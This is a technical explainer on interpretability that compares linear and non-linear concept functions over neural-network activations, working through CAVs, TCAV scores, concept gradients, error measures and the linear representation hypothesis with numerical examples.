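# Linear and non-linear concept functions: how a neural network's hidden activations map to human concepts

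## What a concept function is and what it means for it to be linear

A concept function takes the internal state of a neural network and returns how strongly some human-defined property, such as "stripes" or "negative sentiment", is present in the network's input. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, use concept functions to describe a network in familiar terms. Most concept functions in use are linear, meaning they are weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. Weighted sums take little compute to fit and are easy to turn into an explanation, but they rely on an assumption about how networks store information that may be false for a given concept.

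### Activations, concepts and the function between them

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "cab". The layers in between produce numbers whose meaning nobody specified in advance. For a given input, the numbers from one of these layers form the vector of hidden activations h, with entries h₁ to hₘ, also called the network's representation of the input. This vector can be very long. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 entries after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier,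 and more than a million in a newer one.

A concept is a property of inputs that people define, and the network need not have seen a label for it in training. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an interpretation as a function that maps the network's space, whose axes are pixels and activations, to a person's space, whose axes are concepts.

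Some concepts have a formula, such as the perimeter of a cell in a medical image. Most, such as "striped", have no formula that anyone can write down, so people define them with examples. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search engine for some of their concepts. To fit the concept function for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs them all through the network without changing it, stores the activations at one chosen layer, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. A classifier used as a measuring tool is called a probe, and its concept accuracy is how often it is right about the concept on examples that weren't used to fit it. This accuracy can depend on the layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects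 and people improved in the later layers.

A linear concept function has the form

c(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from the fitting. For a yes-or-no concept, the answer is yes when c(h) is above zero. With two activations, w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, an input with h = (2, 1) gets 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the concept is present. Raising h₁ by one unit always adds the same amount to the result, whatever the other activations are. The points where c(h) is exactly zero form a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. The vector w stands at right angles to it. If some flat boundary has all the examples of a concept on one side and all other inputs on the other, the concept is linearly separable at that layer.

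Two alternatives allow curved boundaries. A kernel classifier compares h with stored training examples h⁽¹⁾, …, h⁽ⁿ⁾:

c(h) = a₁K(h, h⁽¹⁾) + … + aₙK(h, h⁽ⁿ⁾) + b

Here K measures similarity. A usual choice is exp(−γ‖h − h⁽ⁱ⁾‖²), which is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with γ setting how fast. The region where the answer is yes can then have almost any shape, and it can consist of several separate pieces. The other alternative is a small neural network on top of the large one, for instance c(h) = v·ReLU(Ah + u) + b, with a matrix A and vectors u and v to fit. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, points out that both methods move the points into new coordinates in which a flat boundary works. The user of a kernel chooses those coordinates by choosing K, while a neural network learns them from the data.

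### The exclusive-or pattern, underfitting and overfitting

The smallest case in which a linear function fails has two activations, each either 0 or 1, and a concept that is present when exactly one of them is 1 (exclusive-or). The four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and the two where the concept is present are diagonally opposite.

No straight line separates them, and the proof takes a few lines. A linear function that gets (1, 0) and (0, 1) right must have w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To get (0, 0) and (1, 1) right it must have b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Both cannot hold. The best a line can do is three corners out of four, while a network with one ReLU or a kernel classifier with two stored examples gets all four:

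| h₁, h₂ | Concept | Linear: h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 | Small network: h₁ + h₂ − 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) − 0.5 | Kernel: K to (0, 1) plus K to (1, 0), minus 0.9 (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.16 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1, 1 | no | 1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 | −0.16 |

The linear function underfits, which means that some error remains because the chosen family of functions is too simple for the true relation. If the four corners are equally common, the best line stays at 75% accuracy even with a million more examples. The range of relations that a family of functions can fit is its capacity. More capacity fixes underfitting but raises the risk of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples and so doing worse on new ones. The textbook chapter *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting* illustrates this with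 a fair coin. No classifier can predict new tosses better than half the time, but most will do better than that on the tosses they trained on.

Even linear functions can overfit when they are fit to hidden activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues fit their linear classifiers to 60 pictures of a concept and 60 random ones. In a space of 100,352 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 120 points into any two groups, even if the labels are assigned at random. A linear probe with far more activations than examples can therefore score 100% on its training data and still have the wrong shape for the concept, so only accuracy on held-out examples is informative. This is an exception to the usual advice, given in IBM's *What is underfitting?*, that underfitting is easier to spot than overfitting because it already shows on the training data.

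Low held-out accuracy is also ambiguous. It may mean that the network has not learned the concept well at that layer, which is what users of linear probes, including Schmalwasser and colleagues, usually conclude. But it may only mean that a linear probe cannot recover the structure, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In the exclusive-or pattern, for example, the two activations completely determine the concept, yet the line still gets one corner in four wrong. The failure may also be confined to one layer. If the network's next layer computes "at least one of the two is 1" and "not both are 1", the concept is present exactly when both of these hold, and a flat boundary in the new activations separates it without error.

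### Concept activation vectors and TCAV scores

A concept function measures whether a concept is present. Explaining an output also requires knowing how much the output depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues introduced a way to measure this dependence using the concept function. Much later work builds on their method, which relies on the concept function being linear.

They train a linear classifier on, say, striped against random pictures and keep only its weights, scaled to length one:

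v = w / ‖w‖

This is the concept activation vector, or CAV, the direction in activation space along which the classifier's score for "striped" rises fastest. If w = (3, 4), then v = (0.6, 0.8). The established way to obtain it is to train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead subtract the average of all the activations from the average for the concept's examples. This was on average 46 times faster and, under strong assumptions about how the activations are distributed, gives the same direction. Either way, the concept function is w·h + b.

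The next step uses the rest of the network. Let sₖ(h) be the score that the later layers give to class k when they receive the activations h. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for an input x, is its directional derivative along the CAV:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [sₖ(h + εv) − sₖ(h)] / ε = ∇sₖ(h)·v

The gradient ∇sₖ gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation. If the gradient is (2, −1) for a zebra photograph and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A step of 0.01 in the "striped" direction therefore raises the zebra score by about 0.004.

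Finally, the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") sums up a whole class. It is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive:

TCAV score = (number of inputs x in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

If moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity S, so a barely positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead.

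Even a random collection of pictures yields a CAV, because the classifier always returns some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures, and discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one middle layer of an image classifier, the test rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. The test catches directions that change from run to run, but a concept whose true boundary is curved can still give a stable direction and may pass.

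They also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption on each one, and trained four networks on versions of this set that differed in how often the caption was wrong. A network could use the picture, the caption, or both, and its accuracy on photographs without captions indicates how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, the picture's TCAV score and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, to judge which of the two concepts was more important for the same task. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is fair evidence that the linear method can work, but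 it covers only a few concrete concepts that are easy to tell apart, where one would expect a flat boundary to do well.

Kim and colleagues justified the linear form by citing earlier work in which simple linear classifiers had found meaningful directions in activations. *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the CAV with the gradient of a concept function that may be non-linear. It points out that the original method assumes a flat boundary separates the concept in at least one layer of the network.

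### The linear representation hypothesis

The reasons for expecting such a layer to exist usually go by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version that most current work refers to: networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is active with strength xᵢ, then

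h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

so an image with "stripes" at 0.8 and "grass" at 0.3 has activations 0.8·W(stripes) + 0.3·W(grass). The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, since it takes many layers to get from pixels to stripes. Only the step from features to activations is linear. They find this plausible because linear functions make up the great bulk of a network's computation, which makes directions the natural format for its information.

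Their formula maps features to activations. A concept function maps activations back to features, and it can't always recover them exactly. When the feature directions are at right angles to each other, a weighted sum of the activations recovers each xᵢ perfectly. But a network can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. The weighted sum for "stripes" then also picks up a little of the other features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, considered adding to the definition that a linear function can recover a feature's strength up to some noise. Olah wrote that this already follows for one-dimensional features with well-separated directions, but that features with several dimensions might need it as a separate requirement, and was not confident that it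 belonged in the definition. Olah also conceded that the 2022 wording had conflated two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features add up and scale linearly, and considered the second more important.

A network's features can also differ from people's concepts. If a network stores two features linearly and a person asks about their exclusive-or, the hypothesis is true of the features, but a linear concept function for the person's concept can still fail. Something like this happened with a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in an experiment by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, which Lee and colleagues recount. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Colour and ownership are related by exclusive-or: a stone is white when either it belongs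 to the player to move or black is to move, but not both.

How much the hypothesis claims depends on a small word. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two readings, which Lee and colleagues put as follows:

- Strong form: *all* features that neural networks use are represented by linear directions.
- Weak form: *some* features that neural networks use are represented as linear directions.

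Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about the features nobody has found. Smith went further in a later comment, writing that "is wrong" would have made a better title. One counterexample refutes the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several, including language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak form can't be refuted, because it claims only that some features are linear, and a defender can always say that a non-linear feature isn't one of them. It is also little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular concept is linear.

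By the count of Lee and colleagues, two new papers used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 did in 2025, and a substantial share of the literature invokes it simply to justify linear tools. They propose a form that evidence could count against. One first fixes a model M, a layer l, a feature f with its correct values y(x), a distribution of data D, a loss ℓ that says how bad each error is, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at that layer if there are weights W and a constant b for which

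average over x in D of ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

For example, one could claim that some linear function of the activations at layer 10 of a certain language model misclassifies the sentiment of at most 5% of film reviews. This claim could be false, and it implies nothing about layer 20, another model, or restaurant reviews. For the exclusive-or pattern with four equally common corners, every linear function has an error of at least 25%, so the claim that the concept is linear is false with a tolerance of 10% but true with a tolerance of 30%.

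As that example suggests, whether a concept counts as linear depends a good deal on ε, which people have to choose. The definition also leaves out how well a non-linear function would do on the same activations. A linear error of 10% could come from careless labels, in which case no function will do better, or from a curved boundary that a kernel classifier would fit with 1% error. Distinguishing these cases requires fitting both kinds of function and comparing their errors.

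### A concept the network contains and a concept it uses

Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that writers on the subject often merge. The first is that processing the input produces activations from which a linear function can read the concept. A probe can test this. The second is that the later layers use that representation to produce the output. Testing this requires intervening by replacing h with a version in which the concept has a different value and checking whether the output changes as it should. A probe can succeed even if the later layers don't use the concept. In the caption experiment, a probe might well have read the caption from the activations of a network that classified cabs by the picture.

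TCAV draws on both claims. Its CAV comes from a linear probe, so it relies on the concept being linearly readable. The directional derivative is about use, since it measures how the class score responds to a small change in the activations along the probe's direction. If that direction matches the concept poorly, TCAV still produces a score, but the score describes the network's response to something else. Bai and colleagues expect inaccurate sensitivity scores for non-trivial concepts because a linear model fits those concepts badly.

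Anyone who explains a network through a linear concept function therefore needs to find out whether the relation between these activations and this concept is linear enough for w·h + b to capture it. If it isn't, they also need to find out what goes wrong in the explanation.

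## How an underfitted concept function makes an explanation wrong

An underfitted concept function gives wrong values for how strongly the concept is present and for how much the model's output depends on it. Anyone with labelled examples can check for the first error, but the second is harder to notice because nobody has labels for the dependence. Bai and colleagues derived a formula for the dependence that allows the concept to be a non-linear function of the activations. This formula lets us trace how any error in a linear concept function's fit affects the explanation.

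### The concept gradient

Let f(h) be one output of the model, such as the zebra score, as a function of the activations h at some layer. Let g(h) be the true relation between those activations and the concept's value c. In the simplest case, the output depends on the activations only through the concept:

f(h) = p(g(h))

Here p is a function of a single number, and its slope p′(c) is what an explanation should report: how fast the output rises as the concept rises. Nobody knows p, but an analyst can differentiate both f and g. By the chain rule,

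∇f = p′(c)·∇g

so the two gradients lie along the same line and differ only by the factor p′(c). Taking the dot product of both sides with ∇g gives ∇g·∇f = p′(c)·‖∇g‖², and therefore

p′(c) = ∇g·∇f / ‖∇g‖²

The right-hand side is the concept gradient, or CG. It exists wherever ∇g isn't zero.

In a real network the output also depends on things other than the concept, which makes the concept's effect ambiguous. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with an input of two numbers, x₁ for colour and x₂ for shape. The concept is colour, so c = x₁, and the model's output is x₁ − x₂. The step (1, 0) raises the concept by one unit, but so does (1, α) for any α, since shape has no influence on the concept. The output then changes by 1 − α. With α = 0 the effect of colour is 1, with α = 1 it is 0, and with α = 3 it is −2.

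CG uses the shortest step that raises the concept by one unit, which is ∇g/‖∇g‖² (the pseudo-inverse of the gradient). Any other step that does so adds movement at right angles to ∇g, which can change the output but not the concept. In the example, the shortest step is (1, 0), so shape stays fixed and CG gives the sensible answer of 1.

This works because colour and shape have perpendicular axes in the example. Suppose instead that a layer stores h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂. Then the concept (colour) is h₁ − h₂, the output is h₁ − 2h₂, and CG is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The shortest step that raises colour by 1 is now (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers shape by 0.5. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that CG depends on how the chosen layer represents the input. The problem disappears when the output depends on the concept alone, because then every small step that raises the concept by the same amount has the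 same effect on the output. This is true of both worked examples below, so any error in them comes from the concept function.

### Where the linear fit enters

If the concept is linear, g(h) = w·h + b, its gradient is w at every point, and

CG = w·∇f / ‖w‖² = S / ‖w‖

where S is the CAV sensitivity. In the zebra example, with w = (3, 4) and ∇f = (2, −1), S was 0.4, so CG is 0.4/5 = 0.08. Since ‖w‖ is positive, the two always have the same sign, and the TCAV score comes out the same with either. Bai and colleagues take this as the reason why CAVs work well for concepts that really are linear.

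The missing division can still change which of two concepts appears more important. In the researchers' example, the output is 10h₀ + h₁, and the concepts are c₀ = 100h₀ and c₁ = h₁. In terms of the concepts, the output is 0.1c₀ + c₁, so c₁ has ten times the effect of c₀. The CAV sensitivities are 10 for c₀ and 1 for c₁, which reverses the order, while CG gives 0.1 and 1. On a trained bird classifier, the choice of scaling made hardly any difference, and the researchers suspect that activations with such uneven scales are rare.

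If the concept is not linear, fitting a linear function still returns some w. Putting ∇f = p′(c)·∇g into the formula shows what the estimate then is:

w·∇f / ‖w‖² = p′(c) · (w·∇g / ‖w‖²)

The estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by a factor that varies between inputs: the length of the true gradient divided by the length of w, times the cosine of the angle between them. The estimate has the wrong size wherever this factor differs from 1, and the wrong sign wherever the true gradient points more than 90 degrees away from w. TCAV counts only signs, so its score can still be correct if the true gradient changes direction slightly across inputs, but not if it reverses.

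### A concept that turns back

Suppose a layer has a single activation h, spread evenly between −0.5 and 1. The concept is c = h², and the output is y = c. The true effect of the concept on the output is then 1 for every input.

The average of h is 0.25 and its variance is 0.1875. The covariance of h and h² is 0.09375, so the best straight line has slope 0.09375/0.1875 = 0.5 and constant 0.125. The variance of c is 0.075, so the line accounts for 62.5% of the variation in the concept (R² = 0.09375²/(0.1875 × 0.075) = 0.625). The output's gradient is 2h, so the estimated effect is 2h/0.5 = 4h.

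| h | Concept h² | Linear concept function 0.5h + 0.125 | True effect on output | Linear estimate 4h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 1 | −2 |
| −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 4 |

The inputs at h = −0.5 and h = 0.5 have the same amount of the concept and the same output, yet according to the linear explanation, the concept lowers the output in one and raises it in the other. The average of the estimates over all inputs is exactly 1, but this does not hold in general. It happens here because the curve is a parabola and the inputs are evenly spread, so the slope of the best line equals the average slope of the curve. For a single input, the estimate is typically off by about 1.7 (the square root of the mean squared error of 3).

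The estimate is positive only when h is above zero, which covers 1 unit of the 1.5-unit range. The TCAV score is therefore 2/3, when it should be 1. A user would conclude that the concept raises the output for most inputs and lowers it for a third of them, although the output and the concept are identical. More data would not help, because 0.5 is the slope for unlimited data. TCAV's significance test would not detect the error either, because the fitted direction is stable.

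With the correct concept function h², CG is 2h·2h/(2h)² = 1 everywhere except at h = 0, where the gradient vanishes. Because CG divides by ‖∇g‖², small errors in the fitted function can change it greatly near such points. For example, the fitted function (h − 0.05)² still explains 97% of the variation in the concept, but the estimated effect becomes h/(h − 0.05). This is 1.05 at h = 1, but 6 at h = 0.06 and −4 at h = 0.04. The share of positive effects is still 0.97, so a good non-linear fit can give a nearly correct score for a whole class of inputs while the explanations of some individual inputs remain wrong.

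### A concept with no linear part

In the next example, two activations are spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, the concept is c = h₁h₂, and again y = c. The concept is positive when the activations have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, which makes it a smooth variant of the exclusive-or pattern. Raising h₁ raises the concept where h₂ is positive and lowers it by just as much where h₂ is negative. These effects cancel over the whole square, so the best linear fit has zero slope in both activations.

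A flat fit has no direction, but a finite sample always produces one. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treated the CAV as a random vector and derived its average and spread from those of the activations. If the CAV is the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and of the others, then

expected CAV = μ₂ − μ₁, covariance = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

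where μ₂, Σ₂ and n₂ are the mean, covariance and number of the concept examples, and μ₁, Σ₁ and n₁ are those of the others. For inputs with positive and negative h₁h₂, both means lie at the centre of the square. The expected CAV is zero, and all that remains is sampling noise, which with n examples in each group has a variance of 2/(3n) in every direction. A hundred times more examples makes this noise ten times smaller. That would be reassuring, except that the analyst then scales the CAV to length one and is left with a full-length arrow in a random direction.

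The output's gradient is (h₂, h₁), so for any CAV v = (v₁, v₂) the sensitivity is v₁h₂ + v₂h₁. This is positive on exactly half of the square, so the TCAV score is 0.5 whatever the direction of the CAV, which here depends on noise. The significance test would therefore reject a concept that fully determines the output. CG with the right concept function gives 1 everywhere except at the exact centre.

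### The sine-function test

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, the first version of the CG paper, tried both methods on a trained network with known concept effects. Two inputs x₀ and x₁ run from −1.65 to 1.65, and the concepts and target are

c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀), c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁), y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁

The true effects are therefore 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every input. The experiment used a network with four hidden layers, trained to compute y. CAVs were fitted in its first three hidden layers, and for CG, a separate network of the same depth was trained on each concept.

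| Method | Mean squared error of the estimated effect | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| CAV, first hidden layer | 0.0564 | 0.24 |
| CAV, second hidden layer | 0.0347 | 0.19 |
| CAV, third hidden layer | 0.0663 | 0.26 |
| CG | 0.0036 | 0.06 |

The typical CAV error is about as large as the smaller of the two effects, even though both concepts are simple. A sine rises until its argument reaches π/2, about 1.57, and here the argument never exceeds 1.52, so both concepts always increase with their inputs. A yes-or-no version such as "c₁ is above 0.5" is linearly separable in the raw inputs, because it holds exactly when x₁ is above 0.57. The best straight-line fit to the continuous value of c₁ also has an R² of 0.99.

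The slope of c₁ falls from 0.92 in the middle of the range to 0.05 at the ends, but a straight line has the same slope throughout. A linear concept function on the raw inputs would put the effect of c₁ at 0.29 in the middle and 0.015 at the ends, while the true effect is 0.23 everywhere. These estimates all have the right sign, so a TCAV score would not change. But their sizes are wrong, so high concept accuracy doesn't guarantee correct sensitivities.

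The comparison probably overstates CG's advantage somewhat. Bai and colleagues compared raw CAV sensitivities with effects per unit of concept without first dividing the sensitivities by ‖w‖, so some of the CAV error may come from the difference in units rather than from curvature. The comparison also uses only one set of randomly chosen coefficients.

### Four causes of a weak explanation

In practice, nobody has the formula for the concept. When a CAV has low accuracy on held-out examples, changes direction between runs, or gives a TCAV score near 0.5, there are several possible causes. The concept may be absent from that layer's activations, or present in a form that no linear function can detect. The examples may be too few or badly chosen. The concept may also be linearly detectable but not used by later layers.

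| Cause | Linear probe, held out | Flexible probe, held out | CAV with many more examples | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the activations | chance | chance | stays random | averages about 0.5 |
| Present, not linearly | chance (h₁h₂) or mediocre (h²) | good | random (h₁h₂) or stable (h²) | 0.5 (h₁h₂) or 2/3 (h²) |
| Too few examples | poor | poor | settles | may change a lot as examples are added |
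| Present, unused | good | good | settles | depends on noise, or 0 if the sensitivity is exactly 0 |

Every linear measurement gives the same result for an absent concept as for the concept h₁h₂, no matter how much data the analyst collects. Only the flexible probe separates them, and it needs enough examples to avoid overfitting. Examples are often scarce. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, has an average of 50 per concept, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison pictures. Their theorem holds the concept pictures fixed, so it leaves out the error that comes from having only 50 of them.

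Badly chosen comparison pictures are a separate problem, and adding more pictures of the same kind won't fix it. The expected CAV is μ₂ − μ₁, where μ₂ is the average activation for the concept pictures and μ₁ is the average for the comparison pictures, so it depends as much on the comparison pictures as on the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues showed that an attacker who manipulates the CAV can push TCAV scores towards either 0 or 1.

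A concept that the model ignores can look like one with too few examples, because in both cases the TCAV score may vary between runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that when the true sensitivity is close to zero, the CAV converges as examples are added, but the sign of the sensitivity remains random. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

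A good probe result doesn't show that the network uses the concept either. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without the outline of a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on this artefact. They then examined the classifier on images in which the artefact appeared mostly with melanoma. As the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe's normalised importance for the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts and classes. The artefact was visible in the images, so early layers encoded it, and it was correlated with a diagnosis that the classifier did use.

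A more flexible concept function removes one source of error, but CG can still make the opposite mistake and underestimate a concept's importance. Suppose a layer holds two identical copies of a concept, h₁ = h₂, and the output uses only h₁. A concept function that reads h₂ is perfectly accurate, but its gradient is (0, 1) and the output's is (1, 0), so CG is zero for a concept that determines the output. Bai and colleagues warn that redundant information can cause this error. To reduce the risk, they keep the concept network close to the model it explains by starting from the model's own weights and retraining as little as possible. They retrain the last layer first, then unfreeze earlier layers one at a time until concept accuracy on held-out examples stops improving.

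### Error terms for concept explanations

Several recent papers try to measure how far an explanation is from the model. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) use a surrogate, a function meant to reproduce the model's outputs from the explanation alone. They define the error as the average distance between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. They argue that the surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the output.

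In the h² example, take the value of the linear concept function, t = 0.5h + 0.125, as the explanation. A linear surrogate can reproduce at most 62.5% of the variation in the output, but the surrogate (2t − 0.25)² reproduces the output exactly, because 2t − 0.25 equals h. The explanation is equally wrong in both cases, but the flexible surrogate hides the error. Kumar and Ahuja found the same weakness in two published measures, which rebuild the activations from the concepts and run the rest of the model on them. When they gradually replaced explanations with random ones, only the score from their own measure, which uses a linear surrogate, got steadily worse, as it should. Their tests used concepts that an algorithm found by itself, at the last layer of image classifiers.

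Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, split the error into parts. They too deal mainly with automatically discovered concepts, where an encoder turns activations into concept values and a decoder turns these back into activations:

- Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the decoded ones.
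- Fidelity error is the distance between the model's output and its output on the decoded activations.
- Model completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concept values could achieve in predicting the model's output.
- Additivity error is the distance between the output on the decoded activations and the sum of the contributions credited to the concepts, plus a baseline.

All four are root mean squared errors over the inputs. If the later layers can magnify a change in the activations by at most a factor L, then

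completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

and the total error of the credited contributions is at most the fidelity error plus the additivity error. The additivity error is zero when the output is a linear function of the concept values plus a constant. Otherwise it may not be. With one concept value v and the output v², multiplying the value by the gradient credits the concept with 2v², twice the output.

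On ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues found that the fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. With a non-linear decoder, the bound on the total error was 100 to 1,000 times too large, so it is of little use when curvature matters. None of the four terms compares the concept values with human labels, and Kůr and colleagues leave the meaning of the concepts to a separate evaluation. In the h² example, t gives wrong values for the concept but has a completeness error of zero, because it determines h and hence the output.

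ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, starts from labelled concepts. It repeatedly finds the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of concepts that vary together most strongly, and removes what they share before looking for the next pair. It then divides the layer's variance among the concepts, assigning any overlap between correlated concepts to the strongest contributor. The remaining variance is unexplained. ICON gave the microscope artefact an importance below 1% in the last two layers of the clean classifier. In a network that estimates people's age from brain scans, it attributed about 77% of the variance of the final prediction to actual age and under 1% to a few other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained.

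That remainder could come from concepts missing from the list, or from listed concepts that the network encodes non-linearly, since ICON is a linear method. For h², we can calculate the two shares by hand. The concept h² linearly explains 62.5% of the variance of h. Of the remaining 37.5%, the best non-linear function of h² would explain 8 percentage points. The other 30 or so come from the sign of h, which h² doesn't contain and which would have to be added to the list as a separate concept. Rane and colleagues cannot yet separate the two shares for a trained network, and suggest trying a kernel version of their method.

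## Mathematical arguments for and against linear encoding

We can calculate how far a linear function falls short for a concept with a known formula, such as h². Nobody knows the formulas for concepts in a trained network, so several groups have tried to prove from networks' architecture and training that concepts end up as linear functions of the activations. Others have argued that there is no reason to expect this. All of these arguments have premises that hold only for some layers and some concepts.

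### The output layer of a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its last layer turns the text x into activations h(x), and each token y has a vector u(y) of its own. A function called the softmax turns their dot products into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u(y)) / (sum of exp(h(x)·u(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum, so

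ln [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = h(x)·(u(queen) − u(king))

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore a linear function of the last layer's activations, whatever the model has learned. But this function applies to only one pair of words, and the concept of gender covers many. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, count a concept as linear if the differences between the words' vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", point in the same direction for all such pairs. The softmax doesn't guarantee that they do, but if they do, a single direction measures the concept for every pair.

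The definition also leaves out many concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that it only covers yes-or-no concepts that have pairs of single tokens differing in the concept, and that truthfulness has no such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal".

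In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derived the parallel differences from training, using a simplified model of language. In their model, every combination of yes-or-no concepts has its own token. A text fixes some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

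If 60% of people are male whatever their other properties, then after every text that leaves gender open, a well-trained model gives "king" a log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 over "queen", and "man" the same log-odds over "woman". The difference vectors for the two word pairs therefore have the same dot product with the activations of each of these texts. This means that their projections onto the subspace spanned by those activations match, though the vectors can differ outside it. But if men and women are equally common, all these dot products are zero, so both vectors have zero projection onto the subspace and the argument yields no direction for gender.

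Texts that settle the gender do more. After such a text, the probability of the wrong word should be zero, but a softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Let h₁ be the activations for a text that settles the concept as present, h₀ those for a text that settles it as absent, and Δ the difference vector of one pair of words. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then reduces

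exp(−Δ·h₁) + exp(Δ·h₀)

Suppose h₁ = (1, 1) and h₀ = (−1, 1), and Δ starts at (0, 1) for one pair of words and at (0, −1) for another. These two vectors begin as opposites, with a cosine of −1. In both, the first entry grows without limit and the second shrinks towards zero. Their cosine is 0.70 when the first entries reach 1 and above 0.999 when they reach 3. Every Δ ends up pointing in the same direction because the two texts are the same for every pair of words.

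Jiang and colleagues proved this for any two fixed, distinct activation vectors that training can separate in this way. They also proved a version in which the activations are also trained, provided that all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths. Both theorems cover texts that fix only a single concept, which they describe as a subproblem of next-token prediction. In simulations of the full task with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00. The alignment was weaker in the language model LLaMA-2. They attribute this to the complexity of real language, and also suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

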